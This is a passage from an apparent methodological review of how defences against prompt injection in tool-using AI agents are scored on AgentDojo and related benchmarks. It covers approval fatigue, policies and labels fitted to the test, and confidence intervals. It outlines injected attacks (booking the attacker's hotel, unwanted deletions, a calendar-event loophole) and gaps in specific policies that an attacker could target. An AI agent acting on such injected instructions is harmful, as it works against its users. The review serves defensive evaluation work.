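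Wang and colleagues give another reason to count endorsements separately. They argue that labelling data by trustworthiness puts a greater conceptual burden on users than any other security measure they studied, and none of the 21 production systems offers it. An endorsement is a simple form of such labelling. If one endorsement takes as much effort as three approvals, it is still easier than the four approvals needed for the emailed list in task 8, but it would be harder than two approvals.

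### What happens if the user answers wrongly?

TCR@*k* assumes that the user approves every call needed for a solved task. Real users sometimes refuse by mistake, or aren't there to answer. Suppose a user refuses each request with probability *r*, the answers are independent, and a refusal ends the task. The expected completion rate is then:

*s*₀ + *s*₁(1 − *r*) + *s*₂(1 − *r*)² + …

Here *s*₀ is the share of tasks solved without approvals, *s*₁ the share that needs exactly one, and so on. For o3-mini, the published results give these estimates (arithmetic):

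| Share of requests refused | Plain agent, always asks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (TCR@∞) | 63% | 64% | 70% |
| 10% | 58% | 62% | 68% |
| 50% | 41% | 56% | 63% |
| 100% (TCR@0) | 24% | 50% | 59% |

The secure agents depend less on the user, and their advantage grows as the user becomes less reliable. This is a better argument for them than TCR@0 alone, which covers only the case where the user refuses everything.

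Wrong approvals are more dangerous. Kolluri and colleagues say that no attack succeeds in their AgentDojo setup, partly because they assume a person would stop any consequential call that an injection caused. The software alone provides the protection at TCR@0, but at higher values of *k* protection also depends on the user's attention, so points on the same curve don't represent equal security in practice.

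Users may not stay that attentive. Wang and colleagues describe users who become "OK-button machines", and give the example of a programming task that can trigger dozens of requests. They cite research on browser warnings in which users clicked through more than 90% of the warnings without reading them. The obvious remedies also have drawbacks. An "always allow" button, for example, reduces the number of requests, but users may not notice that it also widens what the agent may do.

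Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call confirmation fatigue, and see it as a reason to prefer fixed rules that need fewer requests. In their design, labels determine when a request appears, so an attacker can't make the model skip it. They also warn that an attacker might manipulate what the request shows, and they leave the design of a safe interface to future work. Displaying the labels and the data's origin might help users judge a request.

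They also accept that TCR@0 measures only how often an agent can do without approvals meant to protect against prompt injection. Companies also ask for approval to satisfy regulators or to catch a model's ordinary mistakes, since a call can pass the policy check and still be wrong. A bank that needs a person to sign off every payment would get no benefit from Prudentia's ability to make one alone.

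AgentDojo is a weak test of approval fatigue because even the plain agent that always asks needs less than one approval per solved task, far fewer than the dozens in Wang and colleagues' example. To find out whether fewer requests lead to better decisions, researchers would have to give real people a long series of requests, with some attacks mixed in. Knowing which requests were unnecessary would also help. *RTBAS* labels by hand whether each call should need confirmation, so it can count both unnecessary and missed requests.

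### When the policy supplies the approval

A blocked action doesn't have to end in either a failure or a question to the user. *APPA* describes software that responds to a failed check by listing the remedies that the policy allows:

- The agent can complete a missing step, such as logging a ticket before it sends contract terms to a client.
- It can request a ruling on the exact call from an authority, which may be a fixed rule, a person or a second model.
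- It can pass the data through a trusted tool that, for example, removes personal details.
- It can read the data in a separate branch of the conversation, which may return only a restricted answer such as a number or a choice from a fixed list.

A ruling applies to one call and expires once the agent has used it. It doesn't make the data or the conversation trusted, so a mistaken ruling releases only that call, unlike a mistaken endorsement in Prudentia.

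*APPA* gives a run a utility score of 1 if it passes every check for its task and 0 otherwise. The checks cover real effects, such as which files exist and who received which message. The number of rulings doesn't affect the score. In one of the 20 office scenarios, the agent must obtain outside approval before it records a large bank transfer. A run that gets the approval and finishes the job scores the same as a successful run on a task that needed no approval.

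With the protection on, the agent completed 176 to 180 of 200 runs (88% to 90%) with each of three models. This score is closer to TCR@∞ than to TCR@0, since it includes every exception the policy permits. It isn't equivalent to either, because a rule or a separate branch can clear some blocks without anyone's help. Readers would need to know how many rulings came from people to compare the score with Prudentia's. *APPA* leaves approval fatigue to future work.

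*APPA* does include a small test of whether an agent acts correctly both with and without permission. The agent withheld all 30 deliveries that nobody had authorised and completed 24 of the 30 that someone had. It failed the other six because it used the wrong messaging tool or reworded a required phrase. Two versions of FIDES, under policies that could not match each record to its permitted recipients, blocked all 60 deliveries, including the 30 authorised ones.

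## How much of the score comes from policies, labels and prompts written for the test?

AgentDojo supplies tasks, tools and attacks, but it doesn't label data as trusted or confidential or set rules for which tool calls a secure agent may make. Each team writes its own labels and rules, along with the instructions that tell the model how to work under them.

### Two policies on the same agent

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* provides the clearest evidence of how much a policy alone can change the score. It presents FORGE, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each proposed call, then checks the call against rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The researchers used AgentDojo's plain agent with the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and the tool knowledge attack. They ran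 every configuration through five sweeps, each with 97 attack-free runs and 949 attacked ones.

The first policy takes both its rules, the trusted-action rule and the permitted-flow rule, from FIDES. The second, called the provenance policy, checks the parts of a call separately, testing whether the user requested this kind of action and whether the recipient or target comes from an acceptable source.

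The researchers also tested AgentDojo's tool filter, and ran everything with and without repeating the user's request. Each cell gives the score without the repeated request, then with it:

| Configuration | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 79.0% / 83.7% | 56.9% / 72.5% | 25.2% / 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 72.4% / 73.4% | 63.5% / 69.5% | 4.2% / 3.1% |
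| FIDES-style policy | 32.2% / 33.2% | 31.0% / 34.4% | 1.5% / 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 57.3% / 62.5% | 49.4% / 63.8% | 1.7% / 0.9% |

When the request is repeated, the agent retains 40% of its benign utility under the FIDES-style policy and 75% under the provenance policy (calculated). Without the repetition, the figures are 41% and 73%. The 29-point gap between the two policies is more than twice the 10.9 points that FIDES gained from hiding untrusted text, compared with a plain agent with checks.

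Nearly all of the gap comes from blocked calls. With the request repeated, the FIDES-style policy blocked something in 287 of the 485 attack-free runs, and the agent finished the task in 10 of those. The provenance policy blocked something in 151 runs, and the agent finished 36 of those. In the runs without a block, the agent did about equally well under either policy, solving about 76% of tasks under the first and 80% under the second (calculated).

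The policy also limits how much a better prompt can help. Repeating the request raised utility under attack by 14.4 points with the provenance policy but by only 3.4 points with the FIDES-style policy, which blocked many of the tasks.

### One deletion under both policies

Suppose a user asks the agent to delete the largest file in a folder. The agent lists the files, finds the largest and proposes to delete it. If the listing contains untrusted text, the FIDES-style policy blocks the deletion, whichever file the agent has chosen.

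The provenance policy can allow it, after three checks:

1. The user must have asked for a deletion. The software looks for this only in the user's own request, so an injection cannot supply the consent.
2. The file must be the right one. The user gave no file name, so the software works out from the listing which file is largest and compares it with the agent's choice.
3. No other listing in the conversation may point to a different file.

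Without the third check, an agent that had deleted the largest file could list the files again, find a new largest one, and keep deleting. If a search returned only the file the attacker wants deleted, that file would also count as the largest.

Writing these rules takes much more foresight than writing the two from FIDES. The FIDES-style policy can block an injected deletion without information about which file the user meant, but the provenance policy needs a correct rule for each way a user might identify a target. In a few attacked runs without the repeated request, the agent booked the most expensive hotel in Paris for the attacker. The policy allowed the booking because the user had asked for a hotel on the same dates and no rule checked the price limit or the rating.

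The similar attack success rates therefore show only that both policies stop nearly all of one fixed set of attacks, not that they are equally secure. An attacker who knew the provenance policy could target its gaps. For example, the policy doesn't check the title or time of a new calendar event, so once the user has asked for one event, an injected request for another might pass.

It is unclear how closely the researchers fitted the provenance policy to AgentDojo. In describing the experiment, they mention no tasks set aside to test the policy. Some of its rules concern particular tools in the benchmark, and the loopholes around repeated listings sound like something the researchers noticed while watching agents run. The 29-point gain may therefore be smaller on requests they didn't have in mind when they wrote the rules.

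### The FIDES-style score is not FIDES's score

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* states that FORGE leaves the agent's reasoning loop unchanged, and the test that produced the 33.2% used AgentDojo's built-in agent. That agent has neither hidden variables nor a second model to read them, so the 33.2% is not a new measurement of FIDES.

The FORGE version without the repeated request solved 32.2% of all tasks. Its closest match in Costa and colleagues' results is their plain agent with checks, which solved 40.8%. FIDES itself, with checks, solved 51.7%, so quoting FORGE's figure as FIDES's score would understate it by almost 20 points.

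Even the two plain agents differ by more than eight points, and one reason may be the wording of the rules. For five tools, including those for sending email and creating calendar events, Costa and colleagues allow a call if it meets either of two conditions. An agent can send a message from an untrusted conversation if the recipients are allowed to read the data and the message contains no untrusted link. The description of FORGE's version presents both conditions as prohibitions and doesn't include the rule that meeting one is enough. If the software enforces it that way, it blocks messages that the original rules would allow. The labels may also differ.

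A plain agent under the provenance policy also scored higher than FIDES (57.3% versus 51.7%), but the two agents followed different rules, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding text in variables is unnecessary. Running FIDES under the provenance policy would show whether hiding text adds anything once the rules are more precise.

### Labels taken from the attacks

Costa and colleagues labelled a field in AgentDojo's data untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacker goals targets it. So if any attack uses the body of an email, the body of every email is untrusted. They considered labelling data by its origin instead, since mail servers can authenticate a sender's address and outsiders cannot alter some timestamps, but they chose the simpler rule to get a clear baseline.

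This rule guarantees that no injection in the benchmark arrives as trusted data. The lack of successful attacks against FIDES therefore shows that the software carries the labels correctly and that the rules act on them. It doesn't show whether someone could have chosen the right labels without knowing the attacks in advance, as a company would have to do for its own mailboxes.

These labels could raise or lower FIDES's usefulness score. Fields that an outsider can write to, but that no AgentDojo attack uses, stay trusted, so FIDES can read them freely. A cautious company would mark them as untrusted, and FIDES would then complete fewer tasks. But the rule also marks every email as untrusted, even one from a colleague whose address the mail server has verified, which can prevent FIDES from completing tasks such as the password reset. Costa and colleagues report results for only one set of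 labels, so the net effect is unknown.

The labels also make benign utility depend on the list of attacks. If a later release of AgentDojo placed an injection in a new field, that field would be labeled untrusted and FIDES might fail more tasks, even with no attack present and the same user tasks.

The policies for individual tools involve similar judgements. The paper assigns one to each of 27 tools, and some could reasonably have been different. For example, after reading an untrusted email, an agent may add text to an existing file if the file's readers are entitled to the data, but it may not create a new file. Two tools that only look up the user's own details also require a trusted conversation.

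These choices affect the attack count as well as the usefulness score. With the checks on, AgentDojo's programs counted 3 successful attacks against FIDES and 20 against the plain agent. Costa and colleagues reviewed these cases by hand and removed all of them. In some, the software had blocked the call, but in others the policy had let the attacker's action go ahead. One such attack creates a calendar event with no participants. The researchers don't count this as a successful injection because it leaks nothing, and they note that a small change to the policy would block it. A team with a stricter policy might have counted it as a successful attack.

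### Instructions tuned on the workspace tasks

FIDES's model also needs instructions on how to use variables and the second model. Costa and colleagues wrote long instructions and adjusted them by hand, using GPT-4o on workspace tasks, then used them for the other suites. The one change they describe is for banking, where the instructions explain that transactions refer to the user as "me".

The workspace score is therefore partly a score on tasks used to tune the instructions. With the checks off, FIDES retains 85% of the undefended agent's score in that suite, compared with 71% in travel, 68% in Slack and 66% in banking (calculated from GPT-4o scores). The tuning could explain this difference, but so could the type of task. Nearly half the workspace tasks require only passing hidden text from one tool to another, compared with less than a fifth of the tasks in any other suite. Tuning a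 second set of instructions on the Slack tasks and comparing the two sets would help separate these explanations.

Retention is lower without the workspace suite, as calculated earlier, but this doesn't show how much of the score comes from policies, labels and prompts written for the test. The remaining suites contain a higher share of data-dependent tasks, which could also explain the drop.

The instructions avoid some kinds of tailoring to the test. They contain no solutions to AgentDojo tasks, and their worked example for using the second model's answers involves a made-up tool that generates reports. Their general advice, such as not inventing email addresses, would be useful for office work outside the test.

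Tuning also affects the baseline, since even repeating the request can raise the undefended agent's score. If a team spends weeks on the secure agent's instructions but runs the undefended agent with its default prompt, part of the retention comes from the difference in tuning effort.

### Policies written by a model

A person cannot write a separate policy for every request, so some systems have a language model do it. The simplest example is the tool filter, in which a model picks the tools the agent may use for each task. In the FORGE experiment, the filter kept 88% of the undefended agent's utility when the request was repeated. But it stopped fewer attacks than the two policies because it cannot restrict how the agent uses a permitted tool.

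*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to the arguments of each tool call. A model reads the request and the list of tools, then writes rules, such as one that permits Slack messages only to Alice. It can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules permit anything the old ones did not. If they don't, the software applies them automatically. If they do, either a person has to approve the change or the software follows a standing instruction to accept or refuse it.

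On AgentDojo, the model wrote only some of the policy rules. Shi and colleagues added a rule by hand that always permits harmless tools that only read data, which protects usefulness because the model can't accidentally forbid a search that the task needs. They didn't forbid any tools by hand, and the software accepted every proposed change to the policies. With GPT-4o writing the policies and running the agent, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent kept its usefulness. The initial policy alone, written before the agent had read any untrusted data, reduced the rate to 2.5%.

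Human review reduced it to 0%. Only 6% of the proposed changes expanded the agent's permissions, but in this configuration the reviewer also checked the initial policy for every task, so each request needed at least one review before the agent could start.

The paper's second benchmark, ASB, gives a clearer comparison between generated and hand-written rules. With rules written entirely by the model, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to spot these without knowing in advance which calls to trust. Their hand-written rules, which drew on what they call additional human insights, stopped every attack. This shows that Progent's rules can express a perfect policy for this benchmark, but it is weaker evidence that someone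 who hadn't seen the attacks could have written one.

### A test on unseen tasks

In one experiment, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* scores policies on different tasks from those used to write them. The experiment uses τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's written rules. A model translated the airline's rules into Datalog five times, each time using recordings of ten tasks to check its work. The researchers tested each translation on three other tasks, with five attempts at each.

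The five generated policies completed between 67% and 100% of these runs, averaging 89%. A hand-written policy completed all of them. The generated policies varied this much even though the same procedure generated all five from the same rulebook, so the score of a single generated policy may depend a good deal on luck.

On the recorded tasks, every generated policy's decisions had matched those of a language model acting as judge, except for any mismatches the researchers attributed to the judge's errors. But seven of the eight failures on the new tasks came from a single task, in which the software wrongly blocked a cancellation. Some of the generated policies required an accepted reason for every cancellation, although the original rules required one only when the customer relied on travel insurance. The recorded tasks contained no legitimate cancellation that would have exposed the mistake.

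In the same task, the hand-written policy's rule for recognising a customer's reason also failed to recognise the wording, but the policy allowed the request because there were other valid grounds for cancelling. The provenance policy for AgentDojo has to identify the kind of action a user wants from the user's wording, so unfamiliar phrasing could cause similar problems there.

This comparison favours the hand-written policy in one respect. The ten recorded tasks were separate from the three test tasks, but the paper does not state that the hand-written rules were written without reference to the test tasks. The researchers had used those rules on all 50 airline tasks. The experiment is also very small, and none of its tasks contains an injection.

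### When the policy helps with the task

A policy can raise the usefulness score if its refusals guide the agent to do the task correctly. When FORGE enforced the hand-written policy on the full set of τ²-Bench airline tasks, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. The gain came from the 33 combinations of model and task in which FORGE blocked at least one call, where success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117, it stayed at 84.8%. The blocked calls broke company rules, and passing a task often depends on following those rules, so enforcing them also helped the agent pass.

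In security tests, retention is harder to interpret when a defense's feedback includes part of the correct solution. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats an agent's requests and tool results as database tables and checks where each argument came from. When the system blocks a call, it tells the agent which rule it broke and where to find acceptable data. In one shopping task, the system tells the agent to buy the shirt from the order history, which steers it away from the attacker's product but also repeats part of the correct solution.

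Summers and colleagues measured the effect of these messages on AgentDyn, the benchmark with longer tasks, using the Qwen3 235B model. In all three versions of their system the policies imposed the same restrictions, and attacks almost never succeeded:

| Response to a blocked call | Change in task success |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 points |
| Say only that the call broke a security policy | −10.5 points |
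| Explain the rule and suggest acceptable data | +6.5 points |

The agent scores 17 points higher with the specific messages than with the general one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could see the task when it wrote the specific messages, so the smaller model running the agent may have benefited from a stronger model's understanding of it. A fair baseline would give the undefended agent similar hints.

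On AgentDojo, the system raised task success by an average of 12.7 points across five models and lowered the attack success rate by 23.7 points. The paper gives these changes as percentages, but the attack figures only make sense as percentage points. The test covered 560 cases from the workspace suite, the same number as the attacked pairs in the newer release. Some of the gain in task success probably came from preventing attacks that would have distracted the agent. Kimi K2.5 completed almost every task without protection, and its score fell with the system in place because some generated policies were too strict.

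### Who saw the test tasks first?

Summers and colleagues produced these policies by first having the model write rules for ten tasks, which they corrected by hand. They then gave the model some of the corrected policies as examples for writing the rest, and checked the generated policies against the task and benchmark requirements. They acknowledge that some policies may still be too strict or too loose. Their method doesn't set aside the example tasks or any others for a final test.

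A score becomes less informative when people use the test tasks, attacks or pass criteria to improve the system beforehand. Reading a user's request during the run isn't a problem in itself, because the system would do the same in a real product. Progent's model reads each request this way and writes the initial policy before any untrusted data arrives.

| System | Policy used on AgentDojo | Test material used in preparing it |
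|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Fixed labels and rules | Attacked fields in all suites; workspace tasks for the instructions |
| FORGE, provenance policy | Fixed rules | No separate test tasks described |
| Progent | Fixed rule for harmless tools, plus rules generated for each request | The list of tools |
| Data flow control (Summers and colleagues) | Rules generated for each task | Ten tasks for the first policies; task and benchmark requirements for manual checks |

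A held-out test could work as follows:

1. The policy's authors receive two suites for development. For the other two, they receive only the tool descriptions and a written account of what the organisation wants to protect.
2. They fix all labels, rules, instructions and example policies, and publish them before the test.
3. Another team runs the agent on the two unseen suites, with new attacks in places the authors don't know about.
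4. The undefended agent gets the same chance to have its instructions improved on the development tasks.
5. Several people write policies independently. If a model writes them, it does so several times, and the report gives the lowest and highest scores as well as the average.

The development and test sets have to be split by user task. A single workspace task can appear in 14 attacked pairs, so dividing the pairs at random would put the same request in both sets. Developing on the workspace and travel suites would leave only 37 tasks for the test, including most of the data-dependent ones, so a low score might reflect harder tasks instead of overfitted rules. Repeating the test with the suites swapped would help distinguish between these explanations.

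AgentDojo's tasks and attacks have been public since 2024, so they may be in the training data of a recent model that writes policies. Only a test on new, unpublished tasks would rule that out.

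## How precise is a score from 97 tasks?

An agent that solves 50 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks scores 51.5%. If its developers ran the same test again, it might solve 48 or 53. If they tested it on 97 other tasks of the same kind, it might solve 42 or 59. Readers can't tell how large either kind of uncertainty is if a paper reports only "51.5%".

### Different runs and different tasks

Run-to-run variation is the change in score when the same agent repeats the same tasks. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so an agent may call a different tool or phrase an answer differently on each attempt. Researchers can reduce the resulting uncertainty by repeating the test and averaging the scores.

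Task sampling creates uncertainty because the 97 tasks represent a much larger number of possible requests. Another set of tasks might contain more easy ones, or more that a secure agent cannot do. Repeating the same 97 tasks doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, combine both kinds of uncertainty in one formula. If an agent runs *n* tasks *T* times each, the variance of its average score is:

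σ<sub>b</sub>² ÷ *n* + σ<sub>w</sub>² ÷ (*nT*)

Here σ<sub>b</sub>² measures how much the success rate differs between tasks, and σ<sub>w</sub>² measures how much the result varies when the agent repeats a task. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, but adding runs per task shrinks only the one on the right. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in total and five times as much variance between tasks as within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

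The relevant uncertainty depends on the claim. If a team says that its new agent beats its old one on AgentDojo, only run-to-run variation matters, because both agents face the same fixed tasks. If the team says that its defence lowers usefulness in office work by five points, it also has to allow for the choice of tasks. Readers usually take a utility-retention figure in this broader sense, because few of them are interested only in AgentDojo's simulated tasks.

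Researchers wrote AgentDojo's tasks for the benchmark, so the tasks aren't a random sample of anyone's work. Even the broader interval accounts only for other tasks that the same people might have written in the same way. A company whose requests differ from these faces further uncertainty that no formula can calculate.

### The interval around one score

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For a score *p* from *n* tasks, each run once, the simplest version is the binomial interval:

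*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With a score of 50% on 97 tasks, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 97), or about ±10 points. The interval is widest at 50% and narrows towards either end of the scale, to ±8 points at 80%. It is much wider for a single suite (all arithmetic, for a score of 50%):

| Tasks counted | Value of one task | Binomial interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 1.0 points | ±10.0 | ±9.8 |
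| Workspace (40) | 2.5 points | ±15.5 | ±14.8 |
| Slack (21) | 4.8 points | ±21.4 | ±19.7 |
| Travel (20) | 5.0 points | ±21.9 | ±20.1 |
| Banking (16) | 6.25 points | ±24.5 | ±22.0 |

One lucky guess in banking therefore adds more than six points to that suite's score. Averaging the four suites equally, as Costa and colleagues do, widens the interval for the whole benchmark from ±10.0 to ±10.5 because each banking task then counts for more.

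The binomial interval breaks down near 0% and 100%. If an agent solves all 16 banking tasks, the formula gives ±0, as if it could never fail another one. If it solves 15, the interval extends to 106%. The Wilson interval avoids both problems by finding all the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed score:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

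For 16 out of 16 it gives 81% to 100%, and for 15 out of 16 it gives 72% to 99%.

This matters most for attack success rates, which are often zero. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to follow its developers' standing instructions more reliably, and tested it on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. They give 95% intervals for the model's other scores, but list one trained version's attack success rate as 0.00% with no interval. Their percentages are consistent with whole-number counts out of 330 runs. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 330 extends to 1.2% (calculated here), so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about one successful attack in 87.

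### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose an undefended agent solves 79 of the 97 tasks and a secure agent solves 73. These totals don't show whether the two agents succeed on the same tasks. In this invented example, the secure agent loses 12 tasks that the undefended agent solves and gains 6 that it doesn't:

| | Secure agent solves | Secure agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent solves | 67 | 12 | 79 |
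| Undefended agent fails | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 73 | 24 | 97 |

If *b* is the number of tasks lost and *c* the number gained, the difference and its 95% interval are:

(*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

The secure agent's loss is 6 tasks out of 97, or 6.2 percentage points, with an interval of ±8.5 points. The true effect could be anything from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 15.

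Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for such comparisons. It uses only the 18 tasks on which the agents differ:

(|12 − 6| − 1)² ÷ (12 + 6) = 1.39

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the defence had no effect on usefulness, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24% of the time.

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would widen the interval from ±8.5 to ±11.6 points, and getting back to ±8.5 would then take about 180 tasks per agent. Pairing is more precise because the two agents get the same result on most tasks, with both solving 67 and both failing 12. An unusually hard set of tasks would lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes most of that effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) also advises comparing outcomes item by item.

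Checking whether two published intervals overlap, as readers often do, can miss a clear difference. Suppose the secure agent loses the same 12 tasks and gains none, and so solves 67. The Wilson intervals overlap, at 73% to 88% for the undefended agent and 59% to 77% for the secure one. But if losses and gains were equally likely, all 12 differences would be losses only about once in 4,000 trials. The paired interval for the loss is 6 to 19 percentage points.

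Retention needs its own interval because it is a ratio. In the example with 12 losses and 6 gains, retention is 73 ÷ 79, or 92%, and its interval runs from about 82% to 103% (arithmetic). A common way to calculate the interval is the paired bootstrap. A program draws 97 tasks at random from the original 97, allowing repeats, and keeps both agents' results for each task. It calculates retention for them, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the retention values.

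To show that its defence barely reduces usefulness, a team needs an interval that excludes any loss large enough to matter. A test that finds no significant loss isn't enough. For example, *PIPETTE*'s defence lowered one model's total from 91 tasks to 90. If the model lost five tasks and gained four, the interval would still include a loss of 7 points. FIDES's loss with GPT-4o is much clearer. It solves about 29 fewer tasks than the undefended agent, and whatever mix of lost and gained tasks produced that difference, the interval around its 30-point loss is no wider than about ±15 points (both figures are calculated).

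McNemar's test needs one result per agent for each task. If the agents run each task several times, researchers can instead subtract one agent's success rate on each task from the other's and base the interval on the 97 differences.

All of this requires results for individual items, which suite averages don't provide. A Stanford University lab hosts such results for the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, covering 29 systems and 1,081 items. The systems are language models, some with light defences such as the tool filter. FIDES is not among them, so including it in a comparison would require a similar table of its results. About a quarter of the system-item combinations are missing, so two systems' averages may cover different items. A fair comparison would use only the items both systems attempted.

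### Why 949 attacked runs are not 949 independent tests

Tests under attack involve many more runs, but they appear more precise than they are. The 949 attacked runs in the later AgentDojo release repeat just 97 user tasks, each with 5 to 14 attacker goals. An agent that can't find the right hotel when nobody is attacking it will probably fail all seven attacked versions of that task too. A score of 50% would have an interval of ±3.2 points only if all 949 runs were independent.

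Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of runs per user task and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs that share a user task. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. AgentDojo has about 9.8 attacked runs per task. With an assumed correlation of 0.5:

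design effect = 1 + 8.8 × 0.5 = 5.4
equivalent independent runs = 949 ÷ 5.4 = 176
interval = ±3.2 × √5.4 = ±7.4 points

The result depends on the correlation (arithmetic, for a score of 50%):

| Correlation within a task | Equivalent independent runs | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 949 | ±3.2 |
| 0.30 | 261 | ±6.1 |
| 0.50 | 176 | ±7.4 |
| 0.77 | 122 | ±8.9 |
| 1 | 97 | ±10.0 |

Correlations of 0.30 and 0.77 are roughly the lowest and highest that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. AgentDojo's correlation could lie outside this range because its attacked runs pair the same request with different injections, whereas Mustahsan and colleagues repeated identical questions. Item-by-item results would show the actual correlation. The formula also assumes that every task has the same number of runs. Allowing for the 14 runs of each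 workspace task widens the interval at a correlation of 0.5 to almost ±8 points.

Mu and colleagues' intervals for utility under attack are about as wide as 330 independent runs would give. Their original model scores 24.8%, with an interval from 20.6% to 29.7%. AgentDojo's design makes it likely that some of those runs share a user task. If they do, an interval meant to generalize to similar tasks should be wider.

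Attack success rates also cluster by the attacker's goal. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports five sweeps of the benchmark for the FIDES-style policy without the repeated request. AgentDojo counted 69 successful attacks in 4,745 runs (1.5%), all from two of the 35 attacker goals. One goal is to make the agent recommend a certain hotel, which succeeded in 46 of 100 runs. The other involves adding and removing members of a Slack workspace, and AgentDojo counted 23 of 105 runs as successes although the software had blocked the calls. The other 33 goals never succeeded in 4,540 runs (the run counts are calculated).

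If the runs were independent, the interval for the attack success rate would be 1.1% to 1.8%. That range badly understates how high the rate could go with new attacks. The policy checks tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from recommending the attacker's hotel in its final answer. Adding a few more goals of this kind to the benchmark could multiply the rate without any change in the agent.

### How much agents vary between runs

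The largest recent study of run-to-run variation is on programming. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes bugs in real software. They combined three models, two kinds of agent software and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task.

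For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of a run from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points. A team that ran two identical agents once each could therefore easily report a two-point improvement.

The variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting that makes the model always choose the most likely next word. Small differences in rounding and in how the hardware groups its calculations can change a word, and later steps build on that change. In one example, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then wrote "Let me search" and looked in a single file, while the other wrote "Let me check" and looked through a whole directory. Only the run with the broader search solved the task.

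An average score can also be stable while results on individual tasks vary a lot between runs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of them at least once, but only 15.5% every time. A user who needs a payment to go through on the first attempt every month would care most about the 15.5%.

These results come from programming tasks, which usually take many more steps than AgentDojo tasks. AgentDojo also has fewer tasks (97 rather than 500), which makes the total score less stable. If agents were as inconsistent on each AgentDojo task as on each programming task, the standard deviations would grow by a factor of √(500 ÷ 97), to between 1.6 and 4.1 points (arithmetic).

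Other studies show that consistency depends on both the tasks and the model. Mustahsan and colleagues ran each GAIA question 64 times. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly, and about 70% of the variance in its results came from differences between repeated runs of the same question. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, and repeated runs accounted for 37% of its variance. A secure agent and its baseline can therefore differ in consistency as well as in average score, so researchers should measure the variation in both agents' results.

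Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. They tried 432 configurations, varying the model, the time limit and the instructions, and ran each one five times per task, or 8,640 runs in total. On the three tasks where they could measure progress towards a specialist model's score, about 54% of the variance in that progress among genuine attempts was between runs of the same configuration. Repeated runs gave similar results on a task about classifying DNA sequences but differed far more often on the galaxy task. Four tasks are too few to use the 54% as an estimate for AgentDojo, but the study shows that run-to-run variation can outweigh the effect of changes that developers make on purpose.

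### What five sweeps of AgentDojo show

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports five attack-free sweeps of AgentDojo itself, which show how much scores vary from sweep to sweep. Without the repeated request, the undefended agent averaged 79.0% with a standard deviation of 2.02 points, and the tool filter averaged 72.4% with a standard deviation of 2.39 points.

These are population standard deviations, which describe only the five sweeps that took place. The usual estimate of how much future sweeps would vary is about 12% higher, at 2.26 and 2.67 points. Dividing by √5 gives the standard error of each five-sweep average, 1.0 and 1.2 points. With so few sweeps, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the results are (arithmetic):

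| | Average on these 97 tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 79.0% | ±2.8 |
| Tool filter | 72.4% | ±3.3 |
| Difference | 6.6 points | ±3.6 |

The interval for the difference runs from 3 to 10 points. The tool filter therefore lowers usefulness on these 97 tasks with this model and software, and random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop.

Every sweep used the same 97 tasks, so the spread between sweeps doesn't show how the agents would do on other tasks. The undefended agent's results allow a rough estimate. If it had a 79% chance of success on every task, its sweeps would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation is lower, at 2.26 points, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. By this calculation, about 70% of the variance in its results comes from differences between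 tasks and 30% from repeated runs.

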